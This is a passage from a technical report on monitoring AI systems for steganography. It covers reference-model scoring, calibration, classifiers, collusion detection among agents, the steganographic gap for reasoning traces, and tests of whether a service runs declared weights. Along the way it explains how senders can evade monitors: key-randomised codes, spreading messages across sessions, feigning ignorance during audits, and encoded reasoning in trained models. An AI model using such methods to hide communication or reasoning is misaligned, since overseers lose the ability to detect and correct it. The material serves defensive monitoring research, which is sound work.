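The proof that both error rates fall exponentially with length is less useful for setting a threshold. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.1 nats, the bound on the chance of rejecting a model's own text doesn't fall to 1% until the text is several million tokens long. The experiments needed far less text, so a monitor should measure its error rates instead of relying on the bound.

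### How far apart two models are

The mismatch rates that Fleshman measured show how often two models disagree on a token when given the same random numbers. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, prove the limit that the previous section used to convert such rates into total variation. Suppose the models give token j the probabilities p_j and q_j. The chance that both pick j is at least

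$$\frac{\min(p_j,q_j)}{\sum_i\max(p_i,q_i)}$$

If d is the total variation between the models, the minimums add up to 1 − d and the maximums to 1 + d. The models therefore agree with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d), and their disagreement rate f is at most 2d/(1 + d). It also can't be lower than d, however the two draws are linked. Solving for d gives

$$\frac{f}{2-f}\;\le\;d\;\le\;f$$

A disagreement rate of 35% thus puts the total variation between 21% and 35%. The limits also hold for averages over many positions.

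The last column of the table gives the text length at which the best test, with full knowledge of H and Q, would reject half of honest texts while rejecting 1% of Q's own. It combines the lower limit with Pinsker's inequality. These lengths are upper limits, based on the lowest disagreement rate in each row.

| Monitor's model | Disagreement rate | Total variation | Tokens until half of honest texts fail |
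|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | 0.9–1.2% | 0.5–1.2% | 113,000 |
| 8-bit copy | 3.8–4.9% | 1.9–4.9% | 6,100 |
| 4-bit copy | 8.4–12.1% | 4.4–12.1% | 1,200 |
| Smaller model, same family | 24–37% | 13–37% | 130 |
| Different family | 34–38% | 21–38% | 54 |

The true total variation is probably near the top of each range. Fleshman measured total variation directly for the models in the first row, and the values almost equal the disagreement rates. Daliri and colleagues found that this sampler often comes close to the best possible agreement on real next-token distributions from two Gemma models. In the meeting example, H and Q differ by 10% in total variation and would disagree on 11.3% of announcements, although the bound allows up to 18.2%.

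A smaller model from the sender's family isn't always a better reference than an unrelated model. Text from Qwen 7B disagreed with Qwen 1.5B at 36.9% of positions and with Llama 8B at 34.2%. The Llama figure covers only the 97.5% of tokens that both tokenizers split the same way, which slightly favours Llama. Across all pairs of families, the tokenizers split between 88% and 99.5% of tokens the same way. Compressing an unrelated model to 4 bits changed its disagreement rate by at most about one percentage point, so a monitor that has to use an unrelated model loses little by compressing it.

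### Calibrating the score on honest text

The remedy is to use Q only to calculate a score, not as the standard of normal text. The monitor scores texts it knows to be honest, then checks whether a new text scores unusually high compared with those. It uses the same wrong model to score both, so the gap between Q and H affects both and no longer causes alarms by itself.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, describe a standard way to do this, known as conformal outlier detection. Given n honest texts and any score s for which higher means more suspicious, the p-value of a new text X is

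$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: s(X_i)\ge s(X)\}}{n+1}$$

If 4 of 999 honest calibration texts score at least as high as the new text, its p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. A monitor that flags texts with p-values of 1% or less will flag at most 1% of honest texts, no matter which score it uses or how bad the reference model is. This guarantee requires that the new honest text and the calibration texts come independently from the same distribution, and that the monitor chose its score without looking at the calibration texts.

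With n honest samples, p can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so the number of samples limits how rare false alarms can be. A 1% false-alarm rate needs at least 99 honest texts, and the 0.009% rate from the earlier base-rate example needs about 11,000. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular monitor's true rate can be higher or lower. With a 1% target and only 99 samples, about one monitor in twenty would have a true rate above 3%, while with 9,999 samples the true rate would nearly always be close to 1%.

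Setting detection thresholds on honest text can make a wrong reference nearly as useful as the right one. The crude scheme, which uses all four meeting times equally often, averages 2.18 bits of surprise under Q, compared with 1.78 for honest text. With these thresholds, a monitor using Q needs about 25 announcements to detect the scheme with 5% false alarms and 10% misses, while a monitor that knows H needs about 23.

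But calibration doesn't help if S equals H, because there is no difference to detect. If S differs from H, the monitor still needs a score that responds to the difference. Average surprise can miss it, even with the right weights, so the monitor should also calculate the ranks and PIT values under Q. The PIT histogram of honest text won't be flat, because Q is wrong, but it will have a stable shape that the monitor can learn from honest samples and compare with the histogram of new text.

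### How much text a small shift needs

Subtle senders are much harder to detect this way. Suppose the score is the surprise of each token under Q, with a standard deviation of 2 nats, and hidden messages raise its average by 0.01 nats. A sender could cause such a shift by moving 1% of its probability from one token to another that is one nat more surprising under Q. Write σ for the standard deviation and δ for the shift. If tokens are independent, 5% false alarms and 10% misses require

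$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+1.282)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2\approx 340{,}000\text{ tokens}$$

The two constants are the normal quantiles for the two error rates. At 300 tokens per reply, this is more than 1,100 replies from the same sender. A monitor that knew both S and H would need about 21,000 tokens to reach the same error rates with the 1% gap discussed earlier.

The formula assumes that the monitor knows the honest average exactly. If the monitor instead estimates it from an honest collection as large as the suspect one, each collection must have about 685,000 tokens, twice what the formula gives. With only 100,000 honest tokens, the estimated average has a standard error of 0.006 nats, which is too large to detect a shift of 0.01 nats at these error rates, however much suspect text the monitor collects.

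Tokens in the same reply aren't independent either, because some subjects are more predictable than others. Suppose differences between subjects alone make the average surprise of a reply vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats. The monitor then needs about 4,600 replies, or 1.4 million tokens, even if it knows the honest average exactly. It should estimate the variation between replies, or between conversations if replies within one are related, rather than treat every token as a separate observation.

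Subtracting Q's entropy from the surprise at each position removes much of this variation. If this halved the total standard deviation of the score, the monitor would need only a quarter as much text, so improving the score would help more than moderately enlarging the archive.

### How well surrogate scores work

Researchers who try to detect machine-written text have the same problem, because they often don't know which model wrote it. They call a model that stands in for the unknown source a surrogate. Their work provides the best evidence on how well scores carry over from one model to another, although it aims to separate machine text from human text rather than find hidden messages.

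Radvand and colleagues compared their test, which uses the source model's own probabilities, with Binoculars, a detector by Hans and colleagues that compares the perplexities of two related models. They used three source models and three kinds of text, and allowed each test to flag at most 1% of human texts. Binoculars caught 86 to 99% of the machine texts in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, Wikipedia-style texts by Qwen 32B, it caught only 26%, while the test with the source model's probabilities caught 72%. The AUCs for those texts were much closer, at 0.94 for Binoculars and 0.97 for the other test, so a monitor should look at the detection rate at the false-alarm rate it can tolerate.

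In the same combination, Qwen's own probabilities did far worse, catching 1% of the texts, when the researchers used the average log-probability without subtracting the entropy. A good score computed without the source model can therefore outperform a poor one computed with it.

*Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Chen and Khisti, 2025) introduces SurpMark, a detector for cases where the scoring model differs from the source model. SurpMark sorts tokens into a few levels of surprise, counts the transitions between levels, and compares the counts with those from two fixed references, one of human text and one of machine text. Chen and Khisti report that it consistently matched or beat existing detectors across several datasets and source models. A monitor of AI agents could replace these references with an archive of honest output from the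 deployed system. Transition counts could also expose a sender that leaves average surprise unchanged but disturbs the order of predictable and surprising tokens.

Neither study shows that surrogate scores can find hidden messages. Human and machine text differ so much that Radvand and colleagues usually reached their best detection rates within 30 to 150 tokens, whereas detecting the shift of 0.01 nats took 340,000. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* also warns that comparing log-probabilities across models is brittle and sensitive to differences in style. Calibration protects against a constant difference in style, but not against one that changes when the deployed system gets a new kind of task.

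A monitor that wants to train a detector for a known scheme can't run the scheme on the deployed model, but it can generate stegotext with Q. The honest training text must then also come from Q. If it came from the deployed system, the classifier would learn to tell the two models apart, and could score almost perfectly without learning anything about the scheme. After training, the monitor can set the alarm threshold on honest text from the deployed system, though the detector may still be less sensitive there than it was on Q.

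Sometimes the monitor doesn't need a surrogate. Radvand and colleagues note that several commercial services report token log-probabilities. If a service doesn't, the monitor can estimate the probabilities by repeatedly requesting the next token after the same text. With 1,000 samples at each position, their test did nearly as well as with exact probabilities in most settings. A 300-token text would take 300,000 requests, and the service must be able to continue from an exact prefix. Even 1,000 samples give a coarse estimate. For the four meeting times, the average error is about 2% in total variation, twice the typical gap between two computers that run the same weights.

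### Where honest samples come from

The test's reliability now depends on the calibration texts. The safest source is the deployed model, run by its operator on a sampler the monitor has inspected or with seeds the monitor has supplied. The operator can share the text without releasing the weights. The prompts should have the same mix of tasks, languages and lengths as the traffic under investigation, or the monitor will flag new subjects instead of hidden messages.

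Old logs are another source if they predate any opportunity to tamper with the sampler, but updates to the model or its instructions can make them obsolete. An independent host of the same open model may use different settings, as the evaluation of Kimi K2 providers showed. The monitor can also send its own prompts to the suspected system. This works if the system hides messages only when it writes to its partner, but a system that hides them in every reply would return only stegotext. The monitor would then calibrate on S, and the system's later messages would look normal. For written-out reasoning, *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation* argues that collecting honest samples is circular, an objection discussed in the next section.

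A few stegotexts in an otherwise honest calibration collection mostly cause missed messages, not false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration texts contain messages, and stegotexts always score higher than honest texts. A monitor that aims for 1% false alarms would flag a new text only if at most nine calibration texts scored at least as high. It would never flag an honest text, but it would catch only about 20% of new stegotexts, compared with all of them if the collection were clean.

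Bashari and colleagues found this excessive caution on nine datasets and proved the conditions under which it occurs. False alarms can increase if the contaminating stegotexts tend to score lower than honest texts, which an adversary might arrange. But their formula implies that the increase is small when contamination is rare. Even if all 50 stegotexts scored below every honest text, the false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to at most 1.05%.

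Deleting the most suspicious calibration texts is riskier. If the collection was clean and the monitor removed the 50 highest-scoring of 1,000 texts, its false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to 5.9%, because it would have discarded the texts that show how high normal scores can go. Bashari and colleagues instead have someone label the highest-scoring items and remove only the confirmed outliers. Labeling is harder with hidden messages, because nobody can confirm a good stegotext by reading it. The monitor would need other evidence, such as a recorded seed that doesn't reproduce the text.

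### Allowing for an imperfect reference

Without honest samples, a monitor can still use Q directly if it knows roughly how wrong Q is. It then has to decide whether the source of a text is close to Q or far from it, instead of whether the two are identical. This is called tolerant identity testing. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) defines it with two distances, ε₁ and a larger ε₂. The tester has a full description of Q and samples from an unknown source. It must accept if the source is within ε₁ of Q and reject if the source is at least ε₂ away, and it may do either in between.

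In the meeting example, H is 10% from Q in total variation and the crude scheme is 20% from Q, so a monitor that sets ε₁ to 10% and ε₂ to 20% can accept the honest system and reject the crude sender. But a sender that runs a perfectly secure scheme on Q still passes, because its distance from Q is zero. If the honest system is 35% from Q and a sender differs from the honest system by 1%, the sender is between 34 and 36% from Q. A monitor that tolerates the honest system will then also tolerate nearly all such senders.

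Tolerance also requires many more samples. With n possible outcomes and a fixed ε₂, an exact identity test needs a number of samples proportional to √n. Canonne and colleagues credit Valiant and Valiant with showing that the number grows to n/log n when ε₁ is half of ε₂. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, that is an increase from about 316 samples to 8,700. Measuring closeness by KL divergence instead doesn't bring the number back down to √n, according to *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017).

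Between these extremes, Canonne and colleagues found that the number of extra samples needed depends on ε₁/ε₂², not on ε₁/ε₂. Halving both distances therefore makes the problem harder, even though their ratio stays the same. A small tolerance requires no extra samples, but for 100,000 outcomes that tolerance is at most about 0.3%, again ignoring constants, which is less than the typical difference between two computers running the same weights.

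These sample counts apply to repeated draws from one distribution, such as the first token of the reply to one fixed prompt. Testing the first two tokens together would involve 10 billion possible outcomes, and n/log n would be more than 400 million. The monitor therefore has to query the system repeatedly and test one position at a time. The counts are also for the least favourable reference. Canonne and colleagues give a second formula that depends on the reference, and by that formula the test needs far fewer samples at positions where a few tokens have nearly all the probability.

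They also analyse a version in which the tester has samples from both sources but no description of either. An exact test then needs at least on the order of n^(2/3) samples, about 2,200 for the same vocabulary. If one source is the honest system, the monitor no longer needs Q, and its tolerance only has to cover the variation among honest machines instead of the gap between two models.

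## Testing without a reference model

A monitor that has no model to score a text with can still compare the text with examples of normal text, or look at how agents behave after reading each other's messages. Comparison is easiest when people write the normal traffic, because the monitor then only has to detect that a machine wrote the text, without having to find a hidden message in it.

### When people write the honest traffic

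In 2021, Zhang and colleagues distinguished a language model's imperfect imitation of human writing from the distortion that the embedding method adds, as Yan and Murawaki later did. Both groups left improving the imitation to progress in text generation. A perfectly secure scheme therefore only ensures that stegotext is no further from human writing than the model's ordinary output is.

Reducing the distortion of the model's probabilities doesn't necessarily bring the text closer to human writing. To estimate the overall divergence, Zhang and colleagues converted human sentences and stegotexts into lists of 100 numbers and compared them. On film reviews, their own scheme diverged from human writing by 1.95 bits, while an older scheme, patient-Huffman, diverged by 0.77 bits despite distorting the model's probabilities about ten times as much. The estimate is rough because it assumes the numbers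 are independent and normally distributed.

They also trained two small neural classifiers to separate 1,000 stegotexts from 1,000 human sentences. Accuracy was between 49.6% and 54.8%, where guessing gives 50%. The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so the best result is probably better than chance, but that accuracy is too low to be useful for judging one sentence. The conditions also favoured the sender, because the generator was trained on the same collection that supplied the human sentences, and the classifiers received single sentences in lower case with most of the punctuation removed. The tests by Radvand and colleagues showed that longer passages are easier to classify.

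The value of an alarm depends on how much of the honest traffic is also machine-written. Take a detector that flags 95% of machine text and 1% of human text, and a channel in which one text in 10,000 carries a hidden message and a model writes all of those:

| Honest texts written by AI | Honest texts flagged | Alarms per hidden message found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 106 |
| 1% | 1.9% | 205 |
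| 30% | 29% | 3,074 |
| All | 95% | 10,000 |

The detector narrows the search almost a hundredfold when people write all the honest texts, but it is no better than picking texts at random when AI writes them all, as in messages between AI agents.

Public comment sections are somewhere in between. Fleshman's running example is a model that posts comments under news articles, and his proof compares these comments with honest output from the same model. The proof doesn't cover a moderator whose users are mostly people, because that moderator has a different reference distribution H. The comments could therefore look suspicious to that moderator but normal in a thread where every participant is an AI agent.

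### Classifiers trained on text alone

Where machine-generated text is common, the monitor needs a classifier that separates a model's stegotext from its ordinary output. A text-only classifier uses the words themselves, not their probabilities under a model. It converts each word into a list of numbers, combines neighbouring words in a neural network and produces a score. Training adjusts the network until its scores match the labels on a set of examples.

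Nobody can label real traffic by reading it, so the monitor has to generate its own stegotexts and honest texts to train a classifier. It has to produce the stegotexts with a scheme it already knows, and use the same model and prompts for both kinds of text. If the stegotexts are mostly about football and the honest texts mostly about cooking, the classifier will learn to tell the topics apart instead of detecting hidden messages.

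*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) counts 148 methods for hiding messages in text and 60 for detecting them. Detectors built on pretrained models have gradually come to dominate, especially those using BERT, an early language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. Detectors based on large language models are still rare. The survey lists only five methods suited to these models, and only one of the five works without training.

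People who design hiding schemes usually test them against much older detectors. According to Yan and colleagues, the five most commonly used detectors are small neural networks from 2019 and 2020. The usual test material is film reviews, tweets and news, which have little in common with the logs of AI agents.

Accuracy depends heavily on the scheme, even when the training examples match it. On film reviews, one classifier that Zhang and colleagues used was right 89% of the time for a method that chooses between the two most likely words. It was right 67% of the time for the same method with 32 candidate words, and 55% of the time for their own scheme.

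Another old method in their tests splits the vocabulary at random into equal groups, uses the message to select a group at each step, and writes the most likely word in that group. Detection accuracy was 87% with two groups, 81% with eight and 88% with 32. It probably fell and then rose because the errors changed. With two groups, the text can use only two candidate words at each step. With 32, a word that is almost certain to come next appears only about once in 32 times. A classifier that has learned to detect one of these errors may well miss the other, and there is no reason to expect it to detect a scheme that makes neither.

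Fleshman tested four text-only classifiers on his distribution-preserving scheme. Three were small networks he rebuilt from published descriptions, and the fourth was RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. On the comments from his model-aware tests, RoBERTa's AUC was within 0.007 of chance in every comparison, and the other three were within 0.015. The proof implies this result, so tests on the deliberately flawed 12-bit encoder better show what such classifiers can do.

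On that encoder, RoBERTa reached an AUC of 0.585 for Llama, 0.570 for Qwen and 0.515 for Gemma. With only 200 texts of each kind, the standard error is about 0.03, so the Gemma result is indistinguishable from guessing. More training examples might have helped RoBERTa, but the model-aware detector did better on the same encoder, with an AUC of up to 0.67.

Two of the small networks, FCN and R-BiLSTM-C, didn't detect the flawed encoder in any family. Both are among the five detectors that designers use most often. A monitor should give very little weight to their failure to find anything when a paper offers it as evidence that a scheme is safe.

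Even the best of these results is too weak for judging single comments. By the same calculation as for the AUC of 0.67, an AUC of 0.585 means that the average stegotext scores only 0.3 standard deviations above the average honest text. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor catches about 2% of single stegotexts. To catch 90%, it would have to average 141 comments from the same sender, compared with 34 at an AUC of 0.67.

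A change of topic can undo this. Suppose honest users start discussing something new, and their scores rise by the same 0.3 standard deviations. The false-alarm rate for single comments doubles to about 2%, and a monitor that averages 141 comments flags 90% of the honest senders. A new version of the deployed model could have the same effect. This is the cover-source mismatch described earlier, and correcting it requires fresh samples of honest text for each topic and model.

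Each classifier above was tested on the kind of text it was trained on, so a monitor should treat the reported figures as optimistic until it has tested the classifier on its own traffic. The most helpful published results would be accuracies for classifiers trained on one topic, model or scheme and tested on another.

### Agents that belong to different organizations

The operator of a shared platform has even less information. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, gives the example of a procurement marketplace where agents from competing firms submit bids. A few agents secretly agree on who will win each round and at what price. The operator can log messages, tool calls and timing, perhaps for only some of the agents, but can't inspect any firm's model or private prompts.

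The proposed detector compares word frequencies with those of normal messages and looks for patterns in the timing of messages and in the order and content of tool calls. It also shuffles the agents' identities to check whether the real pairing of agents and outcomes is unusual, and estimates the mutual information between messages and outcomes. A classifier combines these measurements into one score, with an alarm threshold set from episodes without collusion.

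Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}$$

The mutual information between two variables is zero when they are independent. Ghanem describes a code in which a reviewer opens with either a strength or a weakness of the submission. Both openings are common and truthful. If each occurs half the time, and a partner's vote on a different submission matches the opening in 90% of cases, the mutual information between opening and vote is 0.53 bits per review. If the two were unrelated, 18 or more matches in 20 reviews would occur about twice in 10,000 attempts. The operator could therefore find the link even though every review looks ordinary.

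Honest markets contain such links too. A firm with low costs wins more often than its rivals, and a low bid predicts a win. This violates the detector's starting assumption that, without collusion, agents are interchangeable and their messages reveal nothing about the outcome. Setting the threshold on honest episodes corrects for this only if the firms and their costs in those episodes resemble the ones being monitored. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, one of the two that Ghanem plans to report, the formula in the previous section requires at least 999 honest episodes. An operator who can't inspect the agents would have trouble showing that any past episode was honest.

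Colluders with a shared key can also hide the link between messages and outcomes by using one secret random bit per review to decide whether "strength first" means yes or no. The partner can still read the code, but to anyone without the key the opening is independent of the vote, so their mutual information is zero. The operator may still notice that the colluders' actions are related, for example because they take turns winning. That is good evidence of coordination, but the firms could have arranged it outside the platform without any hidden messages.

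Ghanem wants to test the detector against an adversary that adapts. In each round, a program playing the colluders would try variations of its code and keep the one that gets the lowest detector score while still delivering enough bits. Plotting the results would show how quickly detection gets worse. This is a more realistic test than a single score against a fixed code, but the paper has no evidence yet of how well the design works, because Ghanem labels all the numbers in the results tables and the main graph as illustrative placeholders.

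The theoretical limits don't depend on those numbers. Pinsker's inequality again caps the detection rate at √(D/2) above the false-alarm rate, where D is the divergence in nats. If the operator sees only a random share ρ of the colluders' messages, and the messages' divergences add up, the limit falls to √(ρD/2). With a divergence of 0.08 nats, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 20 percentage points if the operator sees every message, and by at most 10 if the operator sees a quarter of them.

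Ghanem also predicts a rate of hidden communication below which detection is infeasible. This prediction assumes that sending more bits makes behaviour more abnormal, which is plausible for improvised codes but not for perfectly secure schemes. Ghanem expects colluders to spread messages over several sessions, because a detector that starts afresh each session discards the earlier evidence. To counter this, Ghanem suggests linking sessions through stable agent identities and adding up the evidence, as in the pooling discussed earlier.

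### Why reasoning traces are a special case

*Reasoning traces* are the text that many models write before they answer. A model could hide information from a monitor in its trace and use it a few lines later, so the sender and receiver may be the same model. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, by Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, argues that no reference distribution is available for such text. To collect benign traces, a monitor would first have to separate them from encoded ones, which is the detection problem itself.

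Normal reasoning also differs between models and between ways of training them, so one model's traces make a poor standard for another's. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a trace from OpenAI's o3 model that contains very odd word choices. These could be a code or a harmless by-product of training, and their oddness alone doesn't show which.

One reply is that a fixed deployment can supply honest samples. If the suspected sender is a program that controls the sampling, the operator can run the same weights and prompts with a sampler it has inspected. The text is then honest by construction, even if it looks strange, so the argument isn't circular for this kind of sender, and the monitor can use the text as described in the previous section.

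The reply fails if the model learned the code during training. Ordinary sampling from its weights then produces encoded traces too, so the "honest" collection contains the code. S equals H, and no test of the text against that reference can succeed. The circularity objection therefore holds for these models, and a monitor needs evidence other than the distribution of the text.

### The steganographic gap

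Anwar and colleagues propose to look for that evidence in how much a message helps its readers. They give the same task, with and without the message, to the receiver and to a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. If the message helps the receiver much more than the trusted model, it probably contains something that only the receiver can use.

Write A for accuracy, R for the receiver and T for the trusted model, with a plus sign for answers given with the message and a minus sign for answers without it. The steganographic gap is

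$$\Delta=(A_R^+-A_R^-)-(A_T^+-A_T^-)$$

Dividing Δ by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, which is the share of the message's usefulness that only the receiver can exploit. The definition also works with measures of success other than accuracy.

For example, suppose an agent's reports secretly mark which pieces of work contain a planted fault. The monitor asks the receiver and the trusted model which pieces those are. Seeing the reports raises the receiver's accuracy from 55% to 95% and the trusted model's from 54% to 62%. Their gains are 40 and 8 percentage points, so the gap is 32 points and the normalised gap is 0.8. With 400 pieces of work and independent answers, the standard error of the gap is about 4.4 points, so a gap of 32 points is clear, but one of 5 points could easily be chance.

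Perfect security doesn't prevent this kind of detection. The text has the same distribution as honest text, but the receiver's answers depend on the hidden content, so the monitor has a second variable to examine, as it does when it knows the random seed. Anwar and colleagues prove that, when the task is to decide whether a text carries a message, half the texts carry one and the receiver is always right, the normalised gap between the receiver and the best trusted reader is 1 − TV. The gap therefore grows as the text is better disguised, from 0.75 for the crude meeting-time scheme to 1 for a perfectly secure scheme.

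The monitor must run the real receiver, including any key it uses, on messages the monitor controls. A developer that operates both agents can do this, but the marketplace operator can't because the receivers belong to other firms.

### What the experiments found

In the simplest experiment, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters wrote traces for mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and a task about coin flips. The same model then acted as the receiver and read the original traces. The trusted reader got copies in which a random share of the words was in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. When the trusted reader was also the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words encoded to 1 with every word encoded.

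Anwar and colleagues then trained models to use code words when tracking whether a coin showed heads or tails. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. The four-word model gained 52 percentage points of accuracy from its own traces, while the two-word model gained 37 points from the same traces. The gap was 15 points, or 0.29 when normalised. For a model with no code-word training, the normalised gap was 0.92, meaning it gained only 8% as much accuracy as the receiver.

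When the model without code-word training read the two-word model's traces, the normalised gap was 0.70. The trusted reader had two unfamiliar words both here and in the 0.29 case, so counting unknown words would be a poor substitute for measuring the reader's performance.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 traces written in a substitution cipher. The model had to write programs with a backdoor triggered by a secret input, and readers had to recover the secret from the trace. The gap grew with the amount of cipher training, and it was smaller for trusted readers based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family share tendencies that help with decoding, or that GPT-5 has stricter guardrails. If guardrails were the cause, part of the gap would reflect unwillingness to answer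 rather than inability to read the cipher.

These experiments support the claim that the gap tracks how much of a code a reader fails to understand. They are weaker evidence that the gap helps detection in practice, because anyone who looked at a Rot13 trace would notice the cipher. None of the experiments used a distribution-preserving scheme, so the case for using the gap on such schemes is still theoretical.

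The gap can also guide attempts to break a code. When a trusted reader had to think longer about the coin traces, it worked out the meaning of "Sun" and "Moon" more often, and the gap shrank. The researchers also trained a small model to rewrite the four-word traces so that they helped the trusted reader without changing the receiver's answer. This nearly eliminated the gap, but a rewriter trained only to preserve the answer and help with the task did not.

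### Choosing a comparable reader

A gap is evidence of a code only if both readers would benefit equally from a message that contained no code. In the Rot13 experiment, a trusted reader with 3 billion parameters produced negative gaps when little of the text was encoded. It was worse at the tasks to begin with, so plain reasoning helped it more than it helped the receiver. In a message that mixes plain and encoded reasoning, this effect could hide a real code.

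The test can also produce false alarms. Anwar and colleagues construct an example with a noisy but unencoded clue. A capable receiver uses it to answer correctly 69% of the time, while a trusted reader that always gives the same answer is correct 50% of the time, so there is a 19-point gap even though nothing is hidden. Poor prompts can also distort the gap, even when the models are capable. The gap is too large if the prompts don't bring out the trusted reader's full ability, and too small if they don't bring out the receiver's.

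A monitor can check the match by measuring the gap on messages known to be honest, but this requires honest samples, which the method was meant to avoid needing. For reasoning traces, explanations by people or an unrelated model could provide a rough check, because they shouldn't contain the receiver's private code. The receiver might still be better adapted to its own style of honest reasoning, so a small gap on its traces would be hard to interpret.

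Anthropic has used a test that compares two versions of the text instead of two readers. Anwar and colleagues describe how the company paraphrased a trained model's reasoning traces, then trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on the originals performed better, that would suggest encoded reasoning. However, paraphrasing can also remove legitimate reasoning steps, which would give that copy an advantage even without a code. The test can also miss a code, either because the code survives paraphrasing or because the base model never learns to use it.

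Some hidden signals help every capable reader equally. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on each loan from the summary alone. Training rewarded it for a negative tone about English applicants and a positive tone about Welsh ones, and penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The trained model and the untrained base model both predicted the decision from the summary with about 88% accuracy. The base model gained more from the summary, so the gap between the trained model's gain and the base model's was negative. Measured by this gap, the summaries contained no steganography, although they still conveyed a discriminatory decision. A monitor should therefore check what the trusted model finds in the text as well as the difference between the readers.

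### Asking the right question in the right context

The gap also depends on the task used to measure it. Rot13 doesn't change digits, so when the researchers left numbers as digits, trusted readers could still solve the problems and the gap stayed near zero. The researchers also inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some traces. When the task was to find them, the gap rose sharply with the amount of encoding, so a monitor that tested only the answers would have missed the remarks.

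Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, someone can hide a payload that is irrelevant to all of them and therefore leaves no gap. Adding tasks can reduce the number of payloads that go undetected but can't eliminate them. Ignoring irrelevant payloads also prevents some false alarms, since a provider's watermark that only identifies the model doesn't help anyone with the task and so causes no gap.

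An audit can also miss a relevant message if it leaves out information the receiver needs to use it. Suppose a hidden bit means either "approve if the ticket number is odd" or "approve if it is even", and the monitor leaves the ticket numbers, which are random, out of the test. The receiver decodes the instruction but can't apply it, so its accuracy doesn't improve. In the deployed system, it sees the ticket number and can apply the instruction. The monitor should therefore replay messages with everything the receiver would have in real use, including tool results and files.

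The effect must also appear during the test. A message that tells an agent to act next month may not change anything it does today. The monitor also needs a controlled environment so that the receiver doesn't make real transfers or delete real files during the test. These conditions are easiest to meet for a reasoning trace that affects an answer immediately, and hardest for agents that keep memories and work together for weeks.

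A receiver that detects the audit can defeat it by answering as if it had never read the message. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that models increasingly show signs of detecting when they are being tested. The monitor can compare the receiver's audit answers with its logged decisions on the same cases. If the receiver acted on information in deployment that it failed to use in the audit, the monitor has reason to investigate, even though the measured gap was zero.

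## Fine-tuned senders and hidden prompts

Most of the senders discussed so far run an unaltered model and control its random draws. A sender can also leave the sampler alone and change the probabilities, by fine-tuning the model's weights or adding to its prompt. The random draws are then genuine, so checking them against a recorded seed reveals the change only if the monitor recalculates the draws with the weights and prompt the system is supposed to use.

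Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose someone fine-tunes the meeting assistant so that each announcement leaks one bit of a confidential code from its prompt. It writes "noon" or "ten" for a 0 and "nine" or "dawn" for a 1, choosing within each pair at the usual odds. Half the bits in the code are zeros, so the fine-tuned model writes "noon" or "ten" 50% of the time, while the declared model writes them 65% of the time. The fine-tuned model's announcements differ from H by 0.15 in total variation. A monitor that knows both distributions needs about 100 announcements to tell them apart, at a 1% false-alarm rate and a miss rate near 50%.

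But harmless training changes the probabilities too. An operator might fine-tune the same assistant for a company that starts work early, which would make "nine" more common. If a test flags every fine-tuned model, an alarm doesn't change the odds that a particular fine-tuned model hides messages.

### Testing whether a service runs the declared weights

Customers who use a model through a company's API (the interface that accepts prompts and returns text) face a similar problem, because the company may have compressed, watermarked or fine-tuned the model without telling them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model the company claims to offer, then tests whether both sets of completions could have come from the same distribution.

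Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let x and x′ be two completions from the trusted copy, y and y′ two from the service, and k(x, y) the number of positions at which two completions have the same token. Then

$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)]$$

If the distributions are the same, completions match across the two sources as often as they do within each source, and the MMD is zero. In the meeting example, two honest announcements match with probability 0.345, two from the leaking model with probability 0.309, and one of each with probability 0.313. The MMD is therefore 0.345 + 0.309 − 2 × 0.313, or about 0.028.

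To test whether an observed value could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the labels "trusted" and "service" many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large. This version of k responds only to how often each token appears at each position. A sender that changed only which tokens occur together at different positions could therefore pass, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the statistic can be zero for two different distributions.

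They tried the test on five Llama and Mistral models, with 25 prompts that asked for continuations of Wikipedia text. A test's power is the share of real differences it detects. With 250 completions of up to 50 tokens from each source, about ten per prompt, the median power against compression and watermarking was 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. Changing the precision from 32 to 16 bits was much harder to detect.

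The same test detected harmless fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples (42 training steps). The learning rate was low, so each step changed the weights very little. Even training on code changed the model's Wikipedia continuations enough for the test to detect. The test would therefore flag many models that aren't sending hidden messages.

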